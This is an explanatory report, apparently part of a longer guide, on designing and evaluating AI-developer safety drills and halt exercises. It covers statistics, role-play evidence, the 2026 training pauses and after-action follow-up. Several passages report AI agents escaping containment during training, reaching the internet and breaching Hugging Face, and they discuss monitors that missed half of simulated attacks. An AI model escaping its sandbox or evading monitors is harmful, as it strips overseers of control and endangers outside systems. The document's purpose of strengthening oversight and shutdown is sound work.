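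Choosing the outcome measure before the exercise prevents the common mistake of checking many measures afterwards and treating a chance improvement in one of them as success. If an exercise has no effect and the developer checks ten unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look like a success.

### Why a handful of teams proves little

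A smaller study might compare three trained teams with three untrained ones. Even if the exercise did nothing, every trained team would beat every untrained team by luck once in 20 times, because there are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six. Any less complete win would be weaker evidence. If the exercise does work, with a d of 0.54, the perfect result would appear only about one time in seven, so the study would usually fail to detect the benefit.

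The table shows the approximate range of true effects that would be compatible with a study that measured a d of exactly 0.54.

| Teams in each group | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|
| 3 | −1.1 to 2.1 |
| 6 | −0.6 to 1.7 |
| 12 | −0.3 to 1.3 |
| 54 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

Six teams in each group are too few to rule out either harm or a very large benefit from the exercise. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.54, a study needs about 54 teams in each group, or 108 in total. If teams' baseline scores have a correlation of 0.7 with their later scores, adjusting for the baseline reduces this to about 28 teams in each group. Testing each team several times also reduces the noise.

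Five developers with 12 teams each could reach that number together, without showing one another their logs, if they used the same protocol and let an outside assessor combine the results. A single company should still run the 12-team version because it would reveal gross failures, such as half the teams never answering the page, but it shouldn't claim from the results that the exercise works.

This design can't evaluate training for top leaders, because a company has only one chief executive and one board. Developers could compare executive groups across companies, but there are so few frontier developers that the results would be suggestive at most. Executives also face pressures that on-call engineers mostly don't, and a practice alert can't reproduce what a company loses by delaying a release.

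## Whether decisions made in a game match decisions made under real incentives

A chief executive who halts a model in an exercise does not affect the company's revenue or share price. The same decision at work might give a rival the lead, drive away researchers who joined to build the best model, and get the chief executive fired. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its expanded monitoring used extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of the computing it monitored. In July, thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted a letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

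Players can be more cautious in a game than they would be at work, or less. Some will halt a model that they would have released at work, because halting it in a game has no real consequences and looks good in front of colleagues. Others will take risks that they would never take at work, because nobody gets hurt, they want to win, or they are curious to see what happens. An organiser therefore can't correct for the bias by discounting every halt.

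### Role-play as a forecast

Studies of past conflicts provide the best evidence on whether role-players make the same decisions as the real parties did. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, disguised eight real disputes and gave people a list of possible decisions for each. Some students used their own judgement to pick the most likely decision, as did experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Other students role-played the parties, and Green counted their decisions as forecasts.

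| Conflict | Chance | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Students in roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists against their government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Sports players against team owners over pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker seeking to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers disputing an investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
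| Employee's grievance over her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The people in the original disputes had money, jobs or a possible war at stake. The students had none of this at stake, yet their decisions matched the real ones about twice as often as either group of forecasters' predictions did. A game without real stakes can therefore tell us something about decisions made under pressure, although the students' decisions differed from the real ones 38 per cent of the time.

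Expertise helped less than people expected. Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to guess how often each group would be right, and their median guess was 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-players. Game theorists with less than five years' experience were right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those with more. The study compared students in roles with experts who forecast without role-playing, so it doesn't show that students would play a developer's executives as well as the executives themselves would.

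*Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) looked for weaknesses in Green's earlier study of six conflicts. Some reviewers had objected that the study had too few participants. Armstrong replied that a survey of experts needs only five to 20 people, and Green had used 21 game theorists. Armstrong also checked whether the choice of conflicts had favoured role-play, and found that role-play reduced errors by about the same amount in easy cases as in hard ones (48 and 50 per cent). Most of the role-players were students, and some may not have taken the task seriously, but that would have made role-play look worse. Armstrong also cited a review of ten studies that found little evidence that paying people makes their forecasts more accurate.

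The points about easy cases and careless students are good. The point about payment does not address the problem for a developer, because paying someone to forecast well is different from making them bear the consequences of a decision. Armstrong was not a neutral judge either. He expected reviewers to reject the study, so he arranged for the journal's editor to accept it provided that Green responded reasonably to their concerns. He and Green later worked together. In Green and Armstrong (2011), *Role Thinking*, novices who interacted in roles matched the real decision 60 per cent of the time across nine conflicts.

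Of the six early cases, the one most like a decision to halt a model involved a drug company deciding what to do about Panalba, which regulators wanted off the market. Role-players were right 76 per cent of the time and students judging alone 34 per cent, but game theorists did better than both. Armstrong left this case out of the main comparison because it didn't involve interaction between opposing parties. The evidence for role-play therefore mostly concerns negotiations with an opponent, and one case is little evidence of how well it works for a leadership team arguing among themselves about a halt.

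A single session is also a weak forecast. When Green combined the results of the separate groups that had played each conflict, the combined forecast was right in seven of the eight conflicts. A developer that wants to predict its own leaders' decisions could have ten small groups of staff play the leadership team, then see how often each decision comes up. Even a result that only a minority of groups reach can be useful. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a publisher and an association of forecasters. Unaided judges put the chance of a cancelled contract at 12 per cent, while the estimate from role-plays was 42 per cent. An agreement was the more likely outcome under both methods, but the parties cancelled the contract.

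### Imagined stakes and the choice of players

Economists have tested whether people choose differently when the money is real. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum with another, who has no say. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, ran one online with 1,195 people and found that unpaid choices clustered more closely around an equal split than paid ones did. They found the same pattern when they repeated it with 308 people and £5. If executives behave similarly, they may agree on the respectable answer in an exercise but disagree when real money is at stake, so a unanimous vote to halt would not be good evidence that the company is united.

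Small prizes may not make decisions in a game more realistic. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (2024) tested the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people contradict the standard theory of rational choice under risk. People departed from the theory more as the stakes rose. Behaviour under large real stakes also resembled behaviour under large imagined stakes more than behaviour under small real stakes. An executive asked to imagine losing $200 million may therefore behave more realistically than one playing for a $100 voucher. But the players in these gambles were risking their own money, and had no rival to face, board to answer to or career to protect.

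A game can match reality on average and still mislead. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, shows that equal averages under real and imagined stakes don't prove that a change in circumstances has the same effect under both. Fitzgerald's *Money Talks Poster* expresses the point in an equation:

Y = α + β₁D + β₂H + β₃DH + error.

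For a developer, Y could be the chance that executives halt a model. D is 1 if a rival is about to release its own model and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 if the stakes are imagined and 0 if they are real. The rival's effect is then β₁ at work and β₁ + β₃ in a game. Suppose that at work executives would halt 80 per cent of the time without a rival and 20 per cent with one, while in the game they halt 50 per cent of the time in both cases. The game would match the real average of 50 per cent but miss the rival's effect, which is a fall of 60 percentage points. Fitzgerald found a similar problem in existing data on gambles, where whether people avoided risk more at high stakes depended on whether the money was real.

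The choice of players adds another bias. Staff who volunteer for a safety exercise probably care more about safety than those too busy finishing the model. If the research lead with the tightest deadline sends a deputy, the exercise leaves out the person most likely to resist a halt.

### The no-delay finding

In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, no team delayed deploying the most advanced kind of AI because of imminent safety concerns. In almost all of them, the facilitator had explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to delay. The players knew of the danger. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk.

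If the facilitators made the offer in, say, 40 independent games and no team delayed, that would normally imply that such teams delay less than about 7 per cent of the time. That estimate is too precise for a finding that rests partly on memory. It also applies only to teams playing under these rules, and the rules may explain much of the result. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI together on the final turn. A team that waited would let the others go ahead and have no later turn in which to benefit, whereas a real company expects to exist next year.

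In the games, teams sometimes paused before anyone had reached such a system but never afterwards, so it matters which of these situations a real decision resembles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the early pauses often prevented a catastrophe, but call them "perhaps less realistic". Agreements to slow down were rare, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity secretly broke them.

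### What developers delayed in 2026

| Decision | What the company held back | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Its Mythos model | It had a lead of several months |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face break-in, and Astra's possible "Critical" abilities |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the internet |
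| Anthropic, announced in November | The start of pretraining for its next model, by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment |

OpenAI reported the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to Fortune (2026), the August pause was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that Anthropic did not think it needed such a pause, because its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require one. Within about two months, Anthropic disclosed a delay of its own.

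Three of these four decisions paused training, which a company can resume after a few weeks. Teams in the games were choosing whether to deploy a system that might decide the contest. OpenAI also acted after its agents had broken through real barriers, whereas a team in the game had only a warning. Neither company stopped all work, since OpenAI continued smaller training runs and Anthropic kept releasing products. The pauses therefore neither refute nor confirm the no-delay finding, because no developer in 2026 faced the choice that the facilitators offered. They do suggest that Gruetzemacher and colleagues were too doubtful about early pauses, at least short ones.

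The Mythos decision is the closest match to the game because it delayed a model rather than a training run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company with that much of a lead loses less by waiting than one whose rival might launch tomorrow, so even this decision is only a mild test of how a developer acts under competitive pressure.

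Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the pretraining run or will see the day it starts. The company's share-sale filing in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, in a section on commercial risks. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so even this critic believes Anthropic delayed something. The filing is better evidence than a blog post, but it doesn't show how much the delay cost or what the company would have done if a rival had been closer behind.

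### When a delay pays

A simple calculation shows why sensible people in different positions may disagree about a delay. Let C be the cost of the delay and L the loss if the model causes a disaster. If the delay cuts the chance of the disaster by d, it saves d × L on average, so it is worthwhile when

d × L > C, or d > C/L.

Suppose a delay for extra testing would cost $200 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 5 to 2 per cent. That three-point reduction would save an average of $300 million, so the delay is worthwhile. It would break even at a reduction of two percentage points.

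| Situation | Cost of delay to the company | Loss the company bears | Break-even cut in risk | Is a three-point cut enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company bears the whole loss | $200 million | $10 billion | 2 points | Yes |
| It bears a fifth of the loss, and others bear the rest | $200 million | $2 billion | 10 points | No |
| It bears the whole loss, but a rival takes $150 million of its business during the delay | $350 million | $10 billion | 3.5 points | No |
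| It bears a fifth of the loss, but would pay $150 million for breaking a promise to delay | $50 million, after avoiding the penalty | $2 billion | 2.5 points | Yes |

The danger is the same in every row, and the executives can agree completely about it, but the incentives differ. In the second row, delaying makes financial sense only if the company bears at least two-thirds of the loss. In the third, the company already bears all of the loss and still wouldn't delay, so making it liable for the damage can't solve the problem. Delaying would make financial sense there only if the rival's gain fell below $100 million.

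Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as one in which a company does better by pressing on regardless of what its rival does. The third row doesn't fit that description, because the company would come out $100 million ahead by delaying if its rival also delayed, and $50 million behind if it delayed alone. It needs assurance that its rival will delay too. The company in the second row wouldn't delay even with that assurance.

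The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race in which the outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the prize, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. An organiser should decide which of these cases the scenario represents, because a promise that the rival could keep in one case would be foolish to keep in another.

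Even executives who count everybody's losses in full may have reason not to delay, because a rival could release an equally dangerous model in the meantime and cancel the benefit. If the chance of that is 50 per cent, the delay cuts the public's risk by only 1.5 points on average, which is below the two-point break-even.

The cost of a delay may also be lower than executives fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning its delay made headlines, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's claim that many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices. If a delay attracts good researchers, C should account for that benefit.

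### Putting the incentives into the game

The game can score the dollar figures above at one point for every $10 million. The company team would then lose 20 points for a delay, and the rival would gain 15. In a disaster, the company would lose 200 points and the public, including the company, would lose 1,000. The facilitator should keep both the company's score and the public's and show players where they differ, because a game that scores only market share would teach players to be reckless.

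The costs assigned in a game can determine the result as easily as a dice bonus can, so the finance department should supply them, and the team should play the decision more than once, at different costs. If executives agree to halt when a delay costs $200 million but refuse at $400 million, the organiser learns roughly where their answer changes. This is more useful than a single vote, although points still can't reproduce the fear of losing a job.

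Having real executives play themselves brings in some of that fear, because colleagues will remember what they said. But few chief executives will say in front of the safety team that they would release the model. The facilitator can collect private answers before the discussion, and can also ask ten groups of staff to predict what the leaders would do. If the leaders all say they would halt and seven groups predict a release, the leaders should find out why their staff expect it.

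Written commitments made in advance change real decisions as well as those made in a game. In August, OpenAI had to decide whether to keep its promise to halt development of a model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI then slowed development, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted its framework required. The promise may well have contributed to the slowdown, since the threshold was already set, but so may the Hugging Face break-in weeks earlier.

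A developer can test a commitment in an exercise by having each executive write down in advance what evidence would make them halt. A few weeks later, two days before a launch, the facilitator presents that evidence and sees who asks for more evidence. In an exercise for OpenAI, the rival team could then release a comparably dangerous model, so that executives could consider using the clause that permits them to relax their own safeguards. For Anthropic, the facilitator could test the company's new rule that it will wait 14 days before using a frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, so the facilitator could give the players a project that advances both safety and capabilities and have them decide whether it may go ahead.

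Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc slowdowns. Amodei himself has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A company has more to lose from breaking a promise if it lodges the promise with an outside assessor who is allowed to publish any breach. In the table's last row, this kind of loss makes the delay worthwhile.

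A rival team should gain whenever the company waits. The rival should be able to promise to wait as well and then secretly break that promise, because a data centre that is training a new model looks much the same from outside as one that is answering customers' questions. The company team then has to decide what proof of the rival's delay it would accept. The rival must also bear some of the loss from a disaster, or players will learn that rivals never slow down.

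### Finding a bad incentive without predicting behaviour

None of these remedies makes a game a reliable forecast of what a particular chief executive will do, but a game can still reveal real incentives. For example, the research lead in an exercise might argue against a halt and, when asked why, mention a bonus that depends on launching by the end of March. The company can confirm the bonus in the employment contract, whether or not it would have swayed the research lead in a real decision.

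After years of running games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that information and lobbying are not enough to change how companies and governments develop AI, and that somebody has to change their incentives. Their games aren't strong evidence for this, because the designers chose the incentives that the players faced. A developer can avoid that weakness by using only incentives that exist in its own pay plans, customer contracts and promises to investors. If players refuse to delay a launch because of a penalty that appears in none of these, the organiser should attribute the refusal to the scoring. If the penalty is in a customer contract, the developer's lawyers can try to renegotiate it before a real launch depends on it.

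## Turning findings into changes and testing them

After an exercise, organisations usually write an after-action report, which records what happened and what should change. Someone then has to make each change and test whether it works, which is easy to neglect because the report feels like the end of the work. For example, if an exercise shows that engineers wait for permission before stopping a run, they will keep waiting unless somebody changes the rule.

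### When to close a finding

UNMC's *After Action Report*, a template for reviewing a hospital's response to COVID-19, ends with an improvement plan table. An AI developer's version should give each finding an owner, a budget, a date and a test. The entries below are invented.

| Finding | Owner | Budget | Date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The on-call engineer couldn't see the backup schedule | Head of infrastructure | Three days of an engineer's time | 15 January | In a night drill, an engineer who hasn't heard about the change finds the schedule within two minutes |
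| The engineer waited for the research lead's approval | Chief executive | None | 1 February | In an unannounced drill, an engineer orders a stop without calling a manager |
| The research lead's bonus depends on launching by March | Head of finance | The cost of a replacement bonus | Before the next launch | The board sees the signed contract |

Each finding should have one owner, who controls the money for the change or can get it. When the owner reports that the work is finished, the organiser marks the finding "changed" but keeps it open until a live drill shows that the change works. Someone other than the owner should judge the result. Posting a revised procedure on the company's website doesn't show that the change works, since the engineer who has to follow it may never have read it.

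The bonus change is hard to test because no drill can show whether a new contract has changed anyone's mind. The board can confirm that the new contract removes the incentive, but the organiser should record the effect on behaviour as untested.

Some deadlines will pass with nothing done. The chief executive should then either fund the change or sign a statement accepting the risk until a set date. The statement is partly meant to be uncomfortable to sign.

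### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic began, the US government held a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a pandemic caused by a new strain of bird flu. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part. In the scenario, according to HuffPost, tourists spread the virus from China and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

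The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the exercise and described the results in its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion in new funding as soon as the virus was identified. The country couldn't make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and it wouldn't be able to import enough during a pandemic.

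Other faults looked much easier to fix. HHS and FEMA sent the White House separate briefings, which caused confusion about whose were official, and kept their information in different computer systems. During the exercise, only three of the 12 states reported being unclear about how the government would distribute its stockpiles. Nearly all 12 confirmed the problem at a meeting afterwards, so an organiser who relied on complaints made during play would have badly underestimated it.

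The report's contents page lists findings, a conclusion and the participants, but no separate improvement plan. In a covering letter dated 9 December 2019, the official in charge, Robert Kadlec, asked partners to "collectively work through the key findings" and to update their documents once they had agreed on solutions. He set no deadline in the letter and named nobody to do the work.

Three weeks later, on 30 December, the CDC, the US public health agency, learned of the outbreak that became COVID-19. The Trump administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons, The New York Times found, according to HuffPost. That spring, hospitals ran short of masks and states bid against one another for supplies. Congress approved its first emergency funding, $8.3 billion, in early March, more than nine weeks after the CDC's first warning. The Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC)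 reviewed the response for almost two years, and its Democratic majority concluded that the government's early actions did not reflect the severity of the crisis. The majority was judging a Republican administration, but the shortages aren't in dispute.

Better tracking wouldn't have prevented all of this. Nobody could have built a mask industry between August and December, and HHS couldn't appropriate $10 billion for itself. Money for preparedness tends to follow real emergencies. Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded* traces some of the funding of the office that ran Crimson Contagion to the $5.4 billion that Congress allocated for Ebola. But the government could have decided in an afternoon who briefs the White House. Even a problem that is expensive to fix usually has a cheap interim measure, and HHS had identified one for the shortages, a strategy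 for rationing scarce supplies. A developer that needs two years to build an isolated network can take this month to reduce the number of people with access to the weights.

### What auditors found

Other exercises also had poor follow-up. In *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 74 biological exercises involving several agencies between 2009 and 2019. It analysed 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and eight from real incidents, and identified more than 500 findings, or about 26 per report.

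GAO concluded that the agencies did not routinely work together to monitor these results, look for patterns and identify root causes. A department may still have tracked its own fixes, but a fault involving three departments could easily recur in exercise after exercise without anyone being responsible for it. GAO made four recommendations to each of four departments, which generally agreed with them. It chose the 19 reports by judgement, so the pattern may not hold for the rest. It also did not examine whether agencies follow up cyber exercises any better.

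A developer can avoid the same problem by keeping one list of findings from exercises and real incidents across all its departments. If "nobody knew who could stop the run" appears in a tabletop exercise in March and in an incident in September, the person who keeps the list should notice the repetition. Twenty-six findings are also too many for most teams to fix at once. It's better to fund five and openly postpone the rest than to set unrealistic deadlines for all 26.

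### What a halt drill has to time

OpenAI has made three claims about stopping its models that a drill could check. The first is only a target.

| Claim | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert within 30 minutes | The monitoring system picks up the activity | The page goes out to staff | Everything before the monitoring system notices |
| A decision within 30 minutes | The page goes out | Staff show that the alarm is false, or decide to pause | Turning the decision into an order |
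| A stop within 35 seconds | Control Room receives the order | The job's last model output | Finding other jobs that need stopping |

The longest delay can come before detection. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. The organiser should therefore plant the forbidden action in the drill and start timing at that moment. Otherwise, a developer could meet all three targets while missing most attacks.

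In the second row, the organiser has to choose when the clock starts, because OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes without specifying whether that time starts when the page is sent or when someone reads it. Starting the clock when the page is sent is better, because the agent can keep acting while the engineer is asleep. OpenAI also wrote that staff are "expected" to pause the activity, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported this as a requirement. A drill would show how staff interpret the wording.

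The last row has a similar ambiguity. In its announcement, quoted in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026), OpenAI counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene". Elsewhere, as NDTV reported, it counts them from when Control Room receives an instruction. The drill should record both times, because they could be minutes apart if the engineer has to look up the job's identifier or find a colleague with the right permissions.

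One fast stop also can't confirm the maximum delay, because the delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier authorisations, and may depend on when the order arrives. If 59 test jobs, stopped at random moments during busy hours, all end within 35 seconds, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of stops under those conditions will meet the limit. Software can run those tests overnight. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job.

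OpenAI tested another of its fixes, new monitoring, by replaying the recorded activity from the July break-in through it. The monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other developers should run similar replays, because they check a change against a real failure. But OpenAI had already studied that failure when it built the monitoring, so the test was easier than a new attack would be. A replay also can't show how staff would respond to the alert.

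The September incident did test the staff. The run continued for about two hours longer than the 30-minute rule would have allowed, assuming the alert had the highest priority.

Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If these work, shutdown in the worst cases will no longer depend on a slow human decision. In some drills, the organiser should secretly switch off automatic shutdown on the copied cluster, because staff who have come to rely on it may take longer to realise that it has failed.

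### A scorecard from two drills

In this invented example, a developer runs a drill in March, buys a faster stop system, and runs another drill in June. Times are in minutes and seconds.

| Stage | March | June | Source of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action until the monitor flags it | 9:00 | 9:00 | Technical |
| Flag until the page goes out | 6:00 | 2:00 | Technical |
| Page until the engineer opens the alert | 4:00 | 3:00 | Staffing |
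| Reading logs until the engineer would stop the run | 14:00 | 13:00 | Doubt |
| Waiting for the research lead's approval | 22:00 | 21:00 | Authority |
| Decision until the order reaches the stop system | 5:00 | 1:00 | Technical |
| Order until the last model output | 8:00 | 0:30 | Technical |
| Total | 68:00 | 49:30 | |

The new system works as the developer intended. The final stage falls from eight minutes to 30 seconds, and the technical stages together fall from 28 minutes to 12.5. But the time from page to decision falls only from 40 minutes to 37. That is still over a 30-minute limit, and it now makes up three-quarters of the total. The three-minute improvement may be due only to a different engineer being on call.

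Making the switch instantaneous would save only another 30 seconds. Letting the engineer act without approval would cut the decision time by 21 minutes, to 16 minutes, at almost no cost. The finding about the slow switch can therefore close in June, while the one about approval stays open until a third drill.

Engineers may be slow to stop a run because they are in doubt or because they lack the authority. To tell these delays apart, the organiser can ask them to write one line in the incident log at the moment they would stop the run if it were up to them. The time before that line is mostly doubt, and the time after it is mostly waiting for permission. This works better than asking the next day, when an engineer may not want to admit to either. The two delays need different remedies. Logs that are easier to interpret can reduce doubt, while a letter granting authority can reduce the wait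 for a manager.

Some doubt is useful, and spending thirteen minutes reading logs is within the rule. The developer should therefore keep a second scorecard for false-alarm drills and check that faster halts haven't come from carelessness.

### Who should see the results

The organiser should send the scorecard and the list of overdue findings directly to the board, because the chief executive may be causing the delay. At OpenAI, the obvious recipient is the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board. Directors need to know which finding has been open longest and who decided not to fund the fix, but they don't need the logs.

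Outside evaluators should see the logs, preferably in a form that staff can't edit, and should come back to repeat the test. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched. METR is well placed to check the others later. Regulators usually need only the basic facts about the drill, the times, and the number of findings that are open, closed and overdue.

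There are serious reasons to keep reports secret. Publishing them helps attackers and may make them less honest. A paper from the National Academies lists concerns about liability among the barriers to insightful after-action reports. Staff who expect a lawyer or a journalist to read their words will write vague criticisms such as "communication could be improved."

But outsiders can't judge an unpublished exercise, and secrecy protects a company from embarrassment as well as from attack. HHS restricted the Crimson Contagion report to people with a need to know and required that it be kept in a locked container when unattended. After a freedom of information request in May 2020, HHS released all 73 pages unredacted in September. The release suggests that the restrictions had outlasted their purpose, though it doesn't prove that an earlier release would have been safe, because the pandemic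 had by then exposed most of the weaknesses. In January 2020, officials in the 38 states that took no part could have used the report's warning about masks.

A developer can publish the times and counts from a drill soon afterward and hold back the details of any fault until it has fixed it. It also needs a deadline for publishing those details, or it could keep a weakness secret forever by never fixing it. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before making it public. Some faults at an AI developer will take longer to fix, and an outside assessor could grant extensions.

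OpenAI already discloses some uncomfortable results. *Safety Systems*, its index of safety publications, lists a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, which came with six initial reports. A company that publishes such reports can probably also publish how many minutes its staff took to stop a practice run.

### Signs of an exercise held for show

- The findings praise the exercise. One item on HHS's list is that Crimson Contagion gave states an opportunity to "test and validate" their plans, which leaves nobody with anything to fix.
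- Every finding belongs to a department or a committee, and none has a budget.
- The organiser announces the drill a week ahead, holds it at 11 a.m. and picks the best team.
- The reported time starts when the engineer opens the alert, so a page that nobody answered for 20 minutes disappears from the result.
- Findings close when someone edits a document.
- The chief executive gives the opening speech and leaves before the first decision.
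- The same fault appears two years running with a new date beside it.
- A year later, nobody can name anything that the company does differently.
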